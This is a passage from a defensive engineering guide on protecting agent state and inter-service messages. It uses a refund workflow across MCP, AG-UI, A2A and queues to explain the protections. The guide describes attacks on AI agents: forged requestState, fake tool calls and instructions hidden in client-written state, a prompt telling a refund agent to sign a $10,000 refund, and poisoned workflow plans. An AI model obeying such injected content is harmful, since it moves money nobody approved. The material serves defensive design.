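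Network settings can also limit the danger. By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine, but an operator who spreads the workers over several machines and opens the port to the network loses that protection. LMCache's official containers ran the program as root, the account with full control of the system. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the public internet, and some clearly belonged to production inference servers. When Orca Security published the SGLang flaws, it had seen no attacks using them.

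### A safe order for loading a payload

These cases suggest an order in which a worker should load a payload. For the kettle refund, it could look like this:

```python
def load_refund(raw, tag):
    if len(raw) > 16_000:              # 1. limit the size
        raise Rejected("too large")
    if not tag_is_valid(raw, tag):     # 2. verify
        raise Rejected("unknown sender or altered")
    data = json.loads(raw)             # 3. parse into plain data
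    check_schema(data, REFUND_SCHEMA)  # 4. validate
    return Refund(                     # 5. build the object
        amount=data["amount"],
        payee=data["payee"],
        notes=data["notes"],
    )
```

1. *Limit the size.* Verifying and parsing both take time and memory, so the worker first rejects anything far larger than a refund. A checkpoint with a long conversation needs a higher limit.
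2. *Verify.* The worker checks the MAC or signature on the bytes exactly as they arrived. Parsers can have flaws of their own, and this order keeps strangers' data away from them.
3. *Parse into inert data.* The worker uses a format that can produce only plain values, with no code for rebuilding objects. The worker's own code fixes the format, so a label in the payload can't select another, and a parsing error leads to rejection instead of a second attempt with pickle.
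4. *Validate against a schema.* A schema lists the permitted fields with their types and ranges. `amount` must be a positive number and `notes` must be text, so a structure disguised as a LangChain object fails here. The worker also rejects fields it doesn't recognize.
5. *Build objects.* The worker's code chooses the class, here `Refund`, and copies in the validated values. The payload never names a class or a function.

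Verification would have stopped outsiders from sending pickles to the inference servers and would have detected edited checkpoints. It would not have stopped CVE-2025-64439 or the LangChain flaw, where a genuine application saved the attacker's data. The later steps stop those attacks because the loader cannot turn data into a function call. They also protect the worker if an attacker takes over a service that holds a valid key.

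The shop may still have unfinished refunds in an old format. Keeping the old loader as a fallback would bring back the weakness in LangGraph's serializer. The shop could instead convert the old checkpoints once, in an isolated process with no keys or network access. The payout worker would then treat the results as unverified until it had confirmed each approval with the review service. If the converter can't read a checkpoint, a staff member can enter the refund again.

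## State sent to a client and returned

So far the refund's state has stayed inside the shop, in a queue, a database or a worker's memory. A service can also send its state to the client that called it and get it back later. The client is outside the shop's control and can read, copy or edit the state. This is still the simplest case to protect, because the same service writes and reads the state, so no other service needs its key.

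### Why MCP servers hand out their state

A tool sometimes needs an answer from a person before it can finish. In earlier versions of MCP, the server kept the call open and sent its question to the client. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that replaced this design, explains where it fails.

Suppose an operator runs two copies of a server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests between them. Copy A sends the question and waits, but the load balancer may deliver the answer to copy B. To match the answer to the question, the operator needs either a database that both copies share or a load balancer that always sends each client to the same copy. Roth and McCaffrey consider the database extremely expensive for simple tools and a potential single point of failure. With fixed routing, the state is lost if copy A crashes. Copy A also has to stay in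 memory while it waits for an answer, which may take days or never come.

In the July 2026 version of MCP, which also removed sessions, the server instead ends the call early and returns its questions with `requestState`, a string containing whatever it needs to continue. The client collects the answers and repeats the original call with the answers and the string, so either copy of the server can now handle it.

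Websites have long done the same with signed cookies and with view state, a hidden form field that Microsoft's ASP.NET framework uses to send a page's state to the browser and get it back. The Model Context Protocol security guidance requires servers to sign any cookie that records a user's consent, or to keep that record in a server-side session.

### A refund confirmed in two calls

Suppose staff now review refunds through an AI assistant, which acts as an MCP client, and the payout worker runs as an MCP server with a tool named `pay_refund`. For the kettle, the exchange works like this:

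1. The assistant calls `pay_refund` with one argument, the refund number `rf_3391`.
2. The payout server gets the agent worker's proposal of $42 to `card_7730`. A staff member has to confirm it, so the server ends the call with the result shown below.
3. The assistant shows the question, and the staff member agrees.
4. The assistant calls `pay_refund` again with the same refund number and a new request ID. It adds the answer, `"confirmed": true`, and the unchanged `requestState`.
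5. The server reads the state to find out where it stopped, and pays.

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund $42 to card_7730?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"confirmed": {"type": "boolean"}},
          "required": ["confirmed"]
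        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoi..."
}
```

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) advises developers to put into the state only what the server can't safely recompute from the call's arguments. The amount and the payee belong there because the agent's model generated both and might generate different values if run again. The state should not include the refund number, since the assistant sends it again with the second call.

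### Editing an unprotected state

The string in this example is plain base64, an encoding that represents bytes as ordinary characters. It involves no key, so anyone can decode it, edit the contents and encode them again. A dishonest staff member, or malware on a staff laptop, could replace the first line below with the second:

```json
{"step": "awaiting_confirmation", "amount": 42, "payee": "card_7730"}
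{"step": "confirmed", "amount": 5000, "payee": "card_9999"}
```

The payout server resumes at the step after the confirmation and sends $5,000 to the attacker's card, although nobody has approved that payment. The staff member was allowed to approve refunds of up to $50 to the customer's card, but by editing the state they can make any payment the payment key allows. Körbächer describes the same attack on a file-deletion tool, in which the client skips the confirmation and replaces the three listed files with a system file.

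Tools that ask questions in several rounds give the client more state to forge. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, each retry includes only the answers to the latest questions, so the tool has to keep earlier answers in `requestState`. If the shop required two confirmations for a large refund, the first would pass through the client as a field in the state, and the client could forge it.

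Google's Agent Development Kit had a related flaw outside MCP. An attacker who could add events to a session's history could forge a confirmation and run unauthorized tools, according to *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The framework didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched the original call. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3.

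### What the specification requires

MCP's specification distinguishes requirements (MUST) from strong recommendations (SHOULD), which a developer may set aside for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* gives servers these rules for `requestState`:

| Rule for the server | Strength |
|---|---|
| Treat the returned state as input that an attacker controls | MUST |
| Protect the state's integrity and reject it if the check fails, whenever it influences authorization, access to resources or business logic | MUST |
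| Bind the state to the authenticated principal | SHOULD |
| Give it a short expiry | SHOULD |
| Bind it to the original request, for example by the method and a digest of the main arguments | SHOULD |
| Enforce single use on the server if the state may take effect only once | MUST |

A server may omit integrity protection only if tampering could at worst make a request fail. The specification also forbids clients from reading or changing the string, but an attacker's client can ignore that rule.

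The proposal by Roth and McCaffrey required servers to bind any user-specific data to the user, but only recommended encrypting the state where tampering was a concern. The final text made integrity mandatory and the binding optional. A server can therefore meet the integrity requirement by signing its state and still accept one staff member's state when another sends it. For a refund, the shop should treat all six rules as requirements.

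### How the Python toolkit seals the state

By default, the main server class in MCP's Python toolkit, `MCPServer`, enforces all of these rules except single use. The developer's code reads and writes plain text, while the toolkit seals the state before it goes to the client and checks it when it comes back.

The toolkit uses *authenticated encryption*, which hides data and protects its integrity in one operation. Its method, AES-256-GCM, combines the AES cipher with a 256-bit key and a mode that adds an authentication tag. To seal a message, the server encrypts it with the key and a fresh random value, producing the encrypted data and the tag. The tag can also cover *associated data*, which stays readable but can't be changed undetected. When the server opens the message, it recomputes the tag and returns nothing if any bit has changed.

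A MAC alone would also have detected the edited refund, but the client could still have read the state. Körbächer warns that client software may copy the string into logs, traces and conversation records even if it never reads the contents. Encrypting the state keeps the customer data in those copies private.

As the source code in Model Context Protocol's *request_state* shows, the toolkit first puts the state in an envelope with several *claims*, which are statements for the server to check later. It then encrypts the whole envelope. An attacker who edits the amount or the payee fails at the tag, before the server looks at any claim. The claims stop attempts to use a genuine state in the wrong place:

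| Claim | Value for the kettle refund | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| `v` (version) | Current envelope format | Reading an envelope by another version's rules |
| `iat` (issue time) | Time of sealing | Accepting a state dated in the future |
| `exp` (expiry) | 600 seconds later | Confirming the proposal the next day |
| `m` (method) | `tools/call` | Using the state in another kind of request |
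| `t` (target) | `pay_refund` | Presenting it to a tool that pays suppliers |
| `a` (argument digest) | Digest of the argument `rf_3391` | Using it to pay a different refund |
| `aud` (audience) | Name of the payout server | Presenting it to another service that happens to have the same key |
| `p` (principal) | The staff member's identity | Use by a colleague who copied it from a log |
| `s` (inner state) | Step, amount and payee | No separate check, since the tag protects it |

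If every check passes, the server replaces the sealed string with the original state and runs the tool. Whichever check fails, the client gets the same message, "Invalid or expired requestState", so an attacker can't tell from the message which one failed. The server logs the real reason.

The token that the client receives also contains a format prefix and a short fingerprint of the key. The tag covers both as associated data, so nobody can relabel the token. The fingerprint lets a server with several keys find the right one. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* describes how to replace a key without interrupting any refunds, using a list in which the first key seals new states and every key can open them:

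1. Give every copy of the server the list `[old, new]`. The old key still seals, but every copy can now open states sealed with the new one.
2. Change the list to `[new, old]`, so that the new key seals.
3. Once every copy has made that change and one full lifetime has passed, remove the old key.

An operator who put the new key first right away would lose some refunds during the change, because copies that don't have the new key yet would reject them.

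### Replay within the ten minutes

The seal doesn't prevent replay. If the same staff member's assistant sends the confirmed call twice within ten minutes, every claim matches both times, and the customer could receive another $42. The payout server must still look up `rf_3391` in its table of paid refunds.

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested what each check contributes. Liu built an agent runtime that protects its approval state in a similar way and also enforces single use. The intact runtime stopped all 18 scripted attacks, which covered many parts of the system, and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu then removed one check at a time:

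| Removed check on the approval state | Attacks that succeeded, out of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, out of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| Integrity | 0 | 25 |
| Principal | 1 | 25 |
| Original request | 0 | 25 |
| Expiry | 0 | 25 |
| Single use | 1 | 25 |

Separate tests aimed at integrity, request binding and expiry each exposed the missing check, so the zeros don't mean that these three checks are unnecessary. The last column may matter more to developers. All legitimate tasks still worked after every removal, so a team that tests only normal use wouldn't notice a missing check.

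Liu's runtime enforces single use by marking each approval as used before acting on it. It also rechecks permissions, so an approval fails if someone has withdrawn the permission behind it. But the record of used approvals exists only in one process and is lost if that process crashes. A shop with several copies of its payout server has to keep that record in a shared database.

A proposal can also stay open longer than ten minutes, because the Python toolkit seals the state again with a new expiry each time the server asks another question. If a client kept returning the call without an answer, and the tool copied the old amount into each new state, a proposal from Monday could still be open on Friday. The shop can prevent this by putting a final deadline in the inner state.

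### Whether anyone confirmed the refund

Liu points out that a valid MAC on the state doesn't show that a person reviewed the action. The client supplies the answer `"confirmed": true`, which the MAC doesn't cover, so a malicious assistant can add it without showing anyone the question. The MAC does limit the damage, because the assistant can approve only the proposed $42 to `card_7730`.

MCP also lets a server direct the user to a web address instead of having the client show a form. The shop could send the staff member to its own review page to log in and decide, then look up the decision when the assistant retries the call. The approval would then never pass through the assistant.

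A client can also omit the state. The Python toolkit treats a call without `requestState` as new and verifies nothing, even if the call already contains an answer. In one of the guide's examples, a tool that creates a database acts on any answer it receives without checking the state. That is harmless when the question is where to put the database, but `pay_refund` must reject a confirmation that arrives without a valid state. Otherwise, an attacker could skip all the checks by deleting one field.

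Developers who build the state by hand also have to record which question each answer belongs to. Suppose the tool first asks whether the kettle was damaged and then whether to pay $42. Without a question ID in the state, the tool could mistake a "yes" to the first question for a "yes" to the second.

### Where the default protection is missing

Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri note in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis for the security company Akamai, that the specification tells developers to verify the state but not how. As a result, the official toolkits differ considerably.

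Python's low-level server class sends the state exactly as written unless the developer adds one line of code to protect it, according to Model Context Protocol's *The low-level Server*. The TypeScript toolkit doesn't protect the state by default either. Its optional helper, documented in Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, signs the state and gives it the same ten-minute lifetime, but leaves it readable. Developers have to set up any binding to a user or method themselves. The PHP toolkit's helper also signs without encrypting, as Model Context Protocol's *RequestStateCodec* warns. For C#, an example in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)* stores the current step as plain base64 and reads it back without verification. The example only reports the step number, but a developer who copied it for payments would make the $5,000 attack possible.

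Even with `MCPServer`, the binding to a principal depends on how users log in. If the server has no login, or a proxy in front of it handles the login, the toolkit has no identity to record and skips the check, unless the developer supplies an identity from another source. If the access token identifies only the client software and not the user, the toolkit binds the state to that software, and everyone who uses it can use each other's states.

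By default, the Python toolkit also generates its key when the server process starts and never shares it. A second copy of the server can't open the first copy's states, and neither can the first copy after a restart. With two copies and random routing, about half of all confirmations would fail. No money would move, but the staff member would have to start again. The new design is meant to let any copy finish a call, so operators running several copies have to configure a shared key. According to the toolkit's guide, the most common reason for a rejected state is mismatched keys, not an attack.

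### Sealed state or a reference

Instead of sending the state itself, the server can keep it in a database and send only a reference, such as `pending:7f3a9c21`. Sealed state and references fail in different ways:

| | Sealed state | Reference to a stored record |
|---|---|---|
| What the server needs | A key on every copy, plus a record of used states if each may count only once | A database that every copy can reach |
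| Withdrawing an approval | The state stays valid until it expires, unless the server checks current records | The server deletes or changes the record |
| Size | The whole state travels in both directions | A short string |
| What a stolen copy allows | Nothing for another user, if the server binds the state to its principal | Nothing for another user, if the server checks who owns the record |

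A reference needs the same owner check as the MCP handles described earlier. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, adds that the server should give the same answer whether a record is missing or belongs to someone else, so an attacker can't use the tool to find valid IDs.

*A2ABreak* (2026) reports that in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to one another, each task belongs to the client that created it, but the surrounding conversation context has no owner. Any authenticated client that knows a context's ID can add a task to it and receive an answer based on another client's conversation. Encrypting or signing the ID wouldn't help, because the attacker presents it unchanged. *A2ABreak* proposes an explicit ownership check, with sharing only if the owner authorizes it.

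Körbächer recommends sealed state as the simplest default for small, short-lived workflows. He prefers a reference when the state is large or sensitive, must change while the client is away, or already belongs in a database. By that test, the refund state should stay on the server, because the shop already stores refund requests and needs a table of payments, so sealing would save it little. Sealing suits a tool that only has to keep track of which region a user chose.

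### Clients that write their own state

AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user-facing apps, lets clients send the agent messages, tools, context and a state object of their own. A seal can't make this client-written state safe to trust, because it only proves that nobody has changed what the server wrote. The server has to decide which parts of the state a client may write, and check those parts.

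Microsoft's security guidance for AG-UI warns that a malicious client can hide instructions for the model in the state. The client can also add false system messages, or messages that imitate tool calls. For instance, a customer's browser could insert a fake earlier reply in which the agent grants $500.

Microsoft advises developers to put a trusted frontend server between an AG-UI server and any browser or mobile app. The frontend server should accept a few well-defined inputs and build the protocol messages itself. In the refund workflow, the intake service could be that server. The browser would send the customer's text and the chosen order, and the intake service would take the role from the login and the limit from the shop's settings. Any customer input in the state still needs the size and schema checks described earlier. AG-UI has no built-in authorization, so the application must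 also generate random session IDs and verify that each session belongs to the caller.

A recent flaw in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, shows how hard it is to clean up a conversation that the client has written. The framework's adapters for AG-UI and a similar interface removed unfinished tool calls from submitted histories, because the model had never made them. According to *CVE-2026-65975* in NVD, the US vulnerability database, the adapters chose which part of the history to check for these calls before they had finished deleting other messages. An attacker could place a forged tool call just before a final message that the adapters would delete. The forged call then became the end of the conversation, and the framework ran it with the attacker's arguments.

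The forged call did not run tools that required approval, but it skipped the model's turn and any safety check a developer had attached to that turn. Pydantic AI's maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0. A frontend that writes the message list itself and takes only text from the customer doesn't have to find forged calls.

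## Signing messages between services

The payout server in the MCP example sealed a message to itself, so one secret key was enough. With the queued refund, the review page writes the approval and a separate program, the payout worker, acts on it. The worker therefore needs a proof it can check, and the choice of key determines who else could have produced that proof.

### Shared keys and private keys

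Suppose the shop gives one MAC key to five services: the intake service, the agent worker, the review page, the payout worker and the reporting tool. An outsider with write access to the queue can no longer forge an approval. But checking a tag takes the same key as making one, so each of the five services can forge messages from the other four. An attacker who takes over the intake service, which faces the internet, could tag a $5,000 approval, and the payout worker would accept it as if it came from the review page.

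The shop could use a different MAC key for each pair of services, so that the intake service has no key for approvals. The payout worker could still forge an approval addressed to itself. This would gain a thief little, since the worker already holds the payment key, but it matters in a dispute. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization gateway for agents, accepts this drawback in return for speed. The gateway shares a key with the user and could produce a valid tag itself, so its records prove nothing to an outsider who distrusts the operator.

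With digital signatures, only the review page has its private key, and every other service can check its approvals with the public key.

| Arrangement | Keys for five services | Who else could forge the review page's approval |
|---|---|---|
| One MAC key for all | 1 | All four other services |
| One MAC key for each pair | 10 | The payout worker |
| One signing key for each group of services | One pair per group | Any service in the review page's group |
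| One signing key for each service | 5 pairs | None |

A central service can also sign on everyone's behalf, which simplifies key management but gives weaker proof of who made a hand-off. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording how a person's authority passes from agent to agent, does this in its first version. Its signatures show that the central issuer recorded a hand-off, but not that the named agent made it. The next version is due to give each agent its own key.

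### Signing the approved refund

The review page could send the payout worker this message:

```json
{
  "type": "refund-approval",
  "from": "review-page",
  "to": "payout-worker",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T11:14:00Z",
  "refund": "rf_3391",
  "approved": true,
  "amount": 42,
  "payee": "card_7730"
}
```

The customer's notes and the token are gone, because the payout worker needs neither. The review page prepares and signs the message in four steps:

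1. *Complete the message.* Any change after signing makes the signature invalid. The agent framework AG2 signs an agent's published description only after filling in its capabilities, and signs it again if a later step rewrites it.
2. *Name the type, recipient and deadline inside the message.* If the message didn't name a recipient, an attacker could copy the approval to another service that trusts the same key. The expiry and refund number limit reuse in the same way as the claims in MCP's sealed state.
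3. *Fix the exact bytes.* A signature covers bytes, and the same refund can be written in many ways. The documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust library, notes that Rust and Python JSON tools can put fields in a different order, which is enough to break a signature. The review page can avoid this by sending exactly the bytes it signed. Alternatively, both sides can convert the data to a canonical form, which fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. Sending the original bytes is simpler for a queue, because the worker doesn't have to rebuild anything.
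4. *Sign, and attach the signature and a key identifier.* AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* suggests carrying the signature in an SQS message attribute, next to the body. A worker that saves only the body to the checkpoint store then loses the proof, just as it loses `SenderId`, so it has to save both.

After checking the message's size, the payout worker verifies the signature before it parses anything:

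```python
SENDERS = {
    "review-key-7": Sender(name="review-page", algorithm="ES256",
                           public_key=REVIEW_KEY, may_send={"refund-approval"}),
}

def open_message(body, signature, key_id):
    sender = SENDERS.get(key_id)
    if sender is None:
        raise Rejected("unknown key")
    if not verify(sender.public_key, sender.algorithm, body, signature):
        raise Rejected("invalid signature")
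    data = json.loads(body)
    if data["from"] != sender.name or data["to"] != "payout-worker":
        raise Rejected("wrong sender or recipient")
    if data["type"] not in sender.may_send or expired(data["expires"]):
        raise Rejected("not permitted or too late")
    return data
```

The `may_send` list prevents the agent worker from approving its own proposals, even with a valid signature, because the worker's entry in the table wouldn't include approvals. The schema check and the comparison with the table of paid refunds still follow.

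The function returns data only if every check passes, so it rejects a message with a missing signature just as it rejects one with a wrong signature. The worker also has to handle the rejected message, because if it merely stops, SQS delivers the message again when the visibility timeout ends. The worker can store a copy for investigation, alert an engineer and delete the original from the queue.

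### Faults that a valid signature can hide

Even with a strong algorithm, developers can lose protection by leaving a field outside the signature. If the review page signs the body but the payout worker reads the amount from a message attribute, an attacker with access to the queue can change $42 to $5,000 without invalidating the signature.

Two programs can also read the same signed bytes differently. Suppose an attacker controls the agent worker and submits a proposal that contains `amount` twice, first as 42 and then as 5000. JSON libraries differ on which value they keep. If the review page's library keeps the first, the staff member sees $42. If the page then signs the original text and the payout worker's library keeps the second, the worker pays $5,000 on a genuine approval. Apache CouchDB, a database, had a similar flaw in 2017 (CVE-2017-12635). A user could become an administrator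 by submitting an account record with two `roles` fields, because the code that validated the record read one and the code that granted access read the other. The review page can prevent the attack by rejecting repeated fields and signing a new message built from the values it displayed.

Some formats state the signing algorithm in the message itself. In 2015 Tim McLean reported that several libraries for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed data, accepted tokens that gave their algorithm as "none". Others let an attacker switch from a signature to a MAC. The library then used the public key, which anyone could obtain, as the MAC's secret. The receiver has to set the algorithm itself, as `SENDERS` does above. The sample verifier in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) likewise permits only ES256.

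The simplest mistake is not to verify signatures, or to verify them only when they are present, which lets an attacker avoid the check by deleting the signature. Teams are likely to introduce this weakness when they add signing to a running system, because old messages in the queue are unsigned. The shop could let the payout worker accept unsigned messages until a fixed date, but they would be as easy to forge as before. Draining the queue first would be safer, as would having the worker confirm every unsigned approval with the review service.

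### How a service gets its key

A service needs some proof of who it is before a key server can safely give it a key. If developers put a password in its configuration for this purpose, anyone who copies the configuration can pose as the service. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that avoids the password by checking how and where a program is running. Its reference software, SPIRE, issues a workload identity to the payout worker roughly as follows:

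1. A SPIRE agent, a helper program unrelated to AI agents, starts on each machine. It proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. The payout worker asks the SPIRE agent on its own machine for an identity, without presenting a password.
3. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system or the container platform what this process is, including which account it runs under. It compares the answer with entries that the operator registered in advance. This check is called *attestation*.
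4. If an entry matches, the worker receives a private key and a certificate for a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/payout-worker`. The first part, `shop.example`, is the trust domain.
5. The certificate is valid for one hour by default. SPIRE replaces it well before it expires, so a stolen key is soon useless.

Attestation is only as precise as the operator's entries. If the reporting tool and the review page run under the same account and the entry specifies only that account, both receive the same identity. An attacker who runs code inside the review page also passes the check, because the process is genuine.

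Services typically use these certificates for *mutual TLS*, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity to the other. However, the payout worker collects the refund message from the broker, so the broker's certificate doesn't identify the author of the approval. A direct connection from the review page would identify the author on delivery, but once the worker saved the message, the next program to load it would have no proof of who wrote it.

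The review page can use its short-lived SPIFFE identity to log in to a key management service, which keeps a longer-lived private key and signs messages on request. This is better than signing with the SPIFFE key itself, because a message can wait in the queue for days, long after the one-hour certificate has expired. The worker then couldn't tell a signature made before the certificate expired from one made later with a stolen key and a false date. An attacker who controlled the review page could request signatures from the service while the break-in lasted, but couldn't steal its key.

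When the shop replaces that signing key, workers must keep the old public key for as long as a valid message might still be waiting. Checkpoints could wait for months, so for them it's easier to have the worker confirm old approvals with the review service.

### When a secure connection is enough

Because encrypted connections don't protect a message while it waits in a queue, AWS's guidance for agent systems recommends signing as well. AWS rates the risk of leaving out message-level protection as high and recommends these measures:

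- Create signing keys in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), with a separate key pair for each *trust zone*, a group of agents that the operator trusts to the same degree.
- Have the sender call the KMS signing function and the receiver call the matching verification function before acting. The receiver rejects anything that fails.
- Encrypt each queue with a key that belongs to its zone, and keep the traffic on private network connections.
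- Rotate the keys, and set alarms for unusual use, such as a sudden rise in signing or a signature from an agent that should only verify.

AWS considers an encrypted connection with authentication "typically sufficient" when agents in one trust zone communicate directly. It recommends adding signatures if a message crosses a trust boundary, carries sensitive data or passes through intermediaries, or if the receiver needs proof of which agent sent it. By that standard, the kettle refund calls for a signature because it goes through a queue. The agent worker's direct request to look up an order might not, since the order service authenticates the caller and answers at once.

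AWS's advice to give each zone its own signing key doesn't meet one of AWS's own goals, that no agent can forge another's messages. If the agent worker and the review page are in the same zone and share its key, either can sign as the other. A key for each zone limits the damage from a stolen key to that zone, but proving which service sent a message requires a key for each service.

RAND mentions signed data exchange in the title of its recommendations but gives no procedure for signing a message. It recommends mutual TLS, JWTs for exchanging credentials, an API gateway as a single entry point, and a queue such as Kafka, RabbitMQ or SQS for large-scale communication. A JWT is signed, but its signature covers the token's contents, not a separate message sent with it. RAND also repeats a definition of data integrity that covers only changes in transit. A shop that followed these recommendations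 would have well-protected connections to and from the queue, but a refund message in the queue would still be unsigned.

Saboo and Dong (2026), both Google employees, take a stricter position in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. They require every agent to sign each change to stored data with its own key, and the database to verify the signature before saving the change, with no exception for internal traffic. In their refund agent example, if an attacker with database access changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the row no longer matches its signature, and a background scan raises an alert. That alert may come after the payment, so the payout worker should also verify the signature when it reads the row.

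In Saboo and Dong's production design, the private key stays in dedicated hardware. Their local demonstration instead uses a MAC key that both the signer and the verifier hold, so it detects changes but can't prove which of them wrote a row.

For the shop, the AWS and Google positions lead to nearly the same result. Money moves only after a message has waited in a queue or a database, and under both positions the shop would sign that message. The positions differ on direct internal calls, where a signature adds little unless the receiver stores the request or may later have to prove who made it.

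### What the A2A protocol signs

Agents from different companies need a shared format before they can check each other's signatures. The A2A protocol provides one only for the *Agent Card*, in which an agent lists its name, skills, login requirements and web address. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets providers sign the card and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting it, but requires neither. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) found that signing was still optional in November 2026 and describes the assurance it provides as a baseline that applies only where agents choose to sign.

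A false card can misdirect the messages that follow. In an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address. A client that accepts the card might then send its refund requests to the attacker.

To sign a card, the provider removes fields that repeat default values, leaves out the signature field and converts the rest to a canonical form. Verification repeats these steps, so a genuine card fails if one program keeps an empty default field and the other removes it. The signature may also include an address for fetching the public key. An attacker can sign a false card with a new key and supply that key's address, so a client should accept only addresses or keys that it already trusts. Even then, as Ghumare explains, the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key.

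The messages that carry tasks have no signature field. Each has an ID, its content, optional references to a task and a context, and a `role`, which shows only whether the client or the server sent it. The specification relies on encrypted connections and requires servers to authenticate every request, so once the server puts a message in a queue, the proof of who sent it is lost.

Developers can add their own data to A2A messages, and some already use existing fields for purposes the protocol doesn't cover. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon describes putting the user's identity in the context ID for the receiving agent to read, but cautions that this works because Eon owns both the sender and the receiver. A draft proposal submitted to the IETF in 2026 would add a signed message with a stated purpose and an expiry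 date, sent over an end-to-end encrypted session. It is not part of A2A.

Public use of A2A is also still small. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid cards. That count leaves out agents on private networks, where much of the traffic between a company's own services would be.

### Signed records behind an unsigned summary

Agents often pass on content they have derived from several messages, and no original sender has signed the result. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, October 2026) tested whether signatures can still help. The study considered a shared library of workflows, which are step-by-step plans that a service distills from many agents' past runs. Other agents download a plan and follow it. An attacker who controls the library can delete, insert, change or reorder steps.

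Li and colleagues tested the attacks on three small language models, using mathematics, programming and fact-checking tasks. The models' accuracy averaged about 62% with the original plans and 17% with altered ones. In the worst case, reordering the steps cut one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 84% to 10%.

In the proposed defense, each agent signs the record of its own run before submitting it. The service filters out suspicious records and builds a plan from the rest. An agent that downloads the plan then proceeds in stages:

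1. It fetches signed records that support the steps up to the next branching point.
2. It verifies their signatures, which exposes any record that the library has changed.
3. It checks whether the order of the steps and their results fit the records, and asks a language model whether the steps match in meaning.
4. If enough records support every step, it carries out those steps, chooses a branch and fetches the records for that branch. Otherwise it stops.

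The table shows averages over four task sets and a mixture of them:

| Method | Altered plans detected | Genuine plans accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signed records with consistency checks | 80% | 85% |
| A language model judges the plan alone | 47% | 64% |
| Comparing the results of similar plans | 38% | 45% |
| Comparing plans by numerical similarity | 33% | 36% |

Signed records helped, but the agent still missed about one altered plan in five and rejected about one genuine plan in seven. A second set of results, apparently for the same configuration, gives a lower detection rate of about 77%. The errors come from judging whether a plan fits the records, since a changed record reliably fails its signature check. Li and colleagues didn't run the same checks on unsigned records, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of signing. In principle, the signatures are essential because without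 them an attacker who controls the library could rewrite the records to match the false plan.

The defense also assumes that most agents are honest, since a compromised agent can sign a false record. The filter for false records classified 93% of records correctly in a test where 90% were genuine. Accepting every record would have scored 90%, so this is weak evidence that the filter works.

A similar problem arises when the agent worker in the refund workflow turns a conversation into a proposed payment. A signature can show that the customer's text is unchanged, but someone still has to judge whether the proposal follows from the text. Where possible, the shop can avoid that judgment by copying the order number and card from signed fields.

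### What signing costs

The published measurements come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea of the cost:

| System | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| *aiAuthZ* | Complete authorization decision using a MAC | Microseconds |
| *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding agent tools | Signing 22 tool descriptions | Under 50 ms |
| *Cartograph* | Verifying one description | Under 1 ms |
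| *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) | One signing request with a software key store | About 10 ms |
| *Hardware Keystores* | The same with a security chip | About 350 ms |
| *Hardware Keystores* | The same with a language model reviewing the request | 1.1 to 1.4 seconds |

The kettle refund waited an hour for a staff member, so even the security chip would add no noticeable delay. Capacity may matter more than delay. The software key store in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* leveled off at about 20 requests per second, or 72,000 an hour, in tests with up to 20 agents signing at once. The version with a language model reached only 0.8 per second, however many agents were waiting, because a single model handled requests one at a time. That rate could be enough for infrequent large payments, but not for every message between busy services.

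Li and colleagues found that their whole check made tasks take 8% to 20% longer, but they didn't measure signatures separately. When a plan had many branches, checking took up to 382 seconds. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the overhead of protecting each message as an open question, particularly for newer signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

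### A genuine signature on a false claim

In Saboo and Dong's example, an attacker with no access to the database or the signing key asks the refund agent for $10,000 on a $149 order and tells it to "sign off on the transaction". If the model complies, the agent signs the false refund with its own key, and the database verifies the signature correctly. Saboo and Dong therefore add a separate gateway that enforces the refund limit.

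In the shop, the agent worker and the review page would also put genuine signatures on their messages for the $500 refund from the planted note. The payout worker could verify which service sent each message, but it would still have no proof of which customer they were acting for or what that customer was entitled to receive.

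## Carrying the user's identity and the task's limits through the chain

A signed approval lets the payout worker identify the service that approved the refund. The worker also needs proof that the refund belongs to customer `cust_4821`, that the money should go to the card used for the order, and that the shop's ceiling is $50.

### Forwarding the user's token or using a service account

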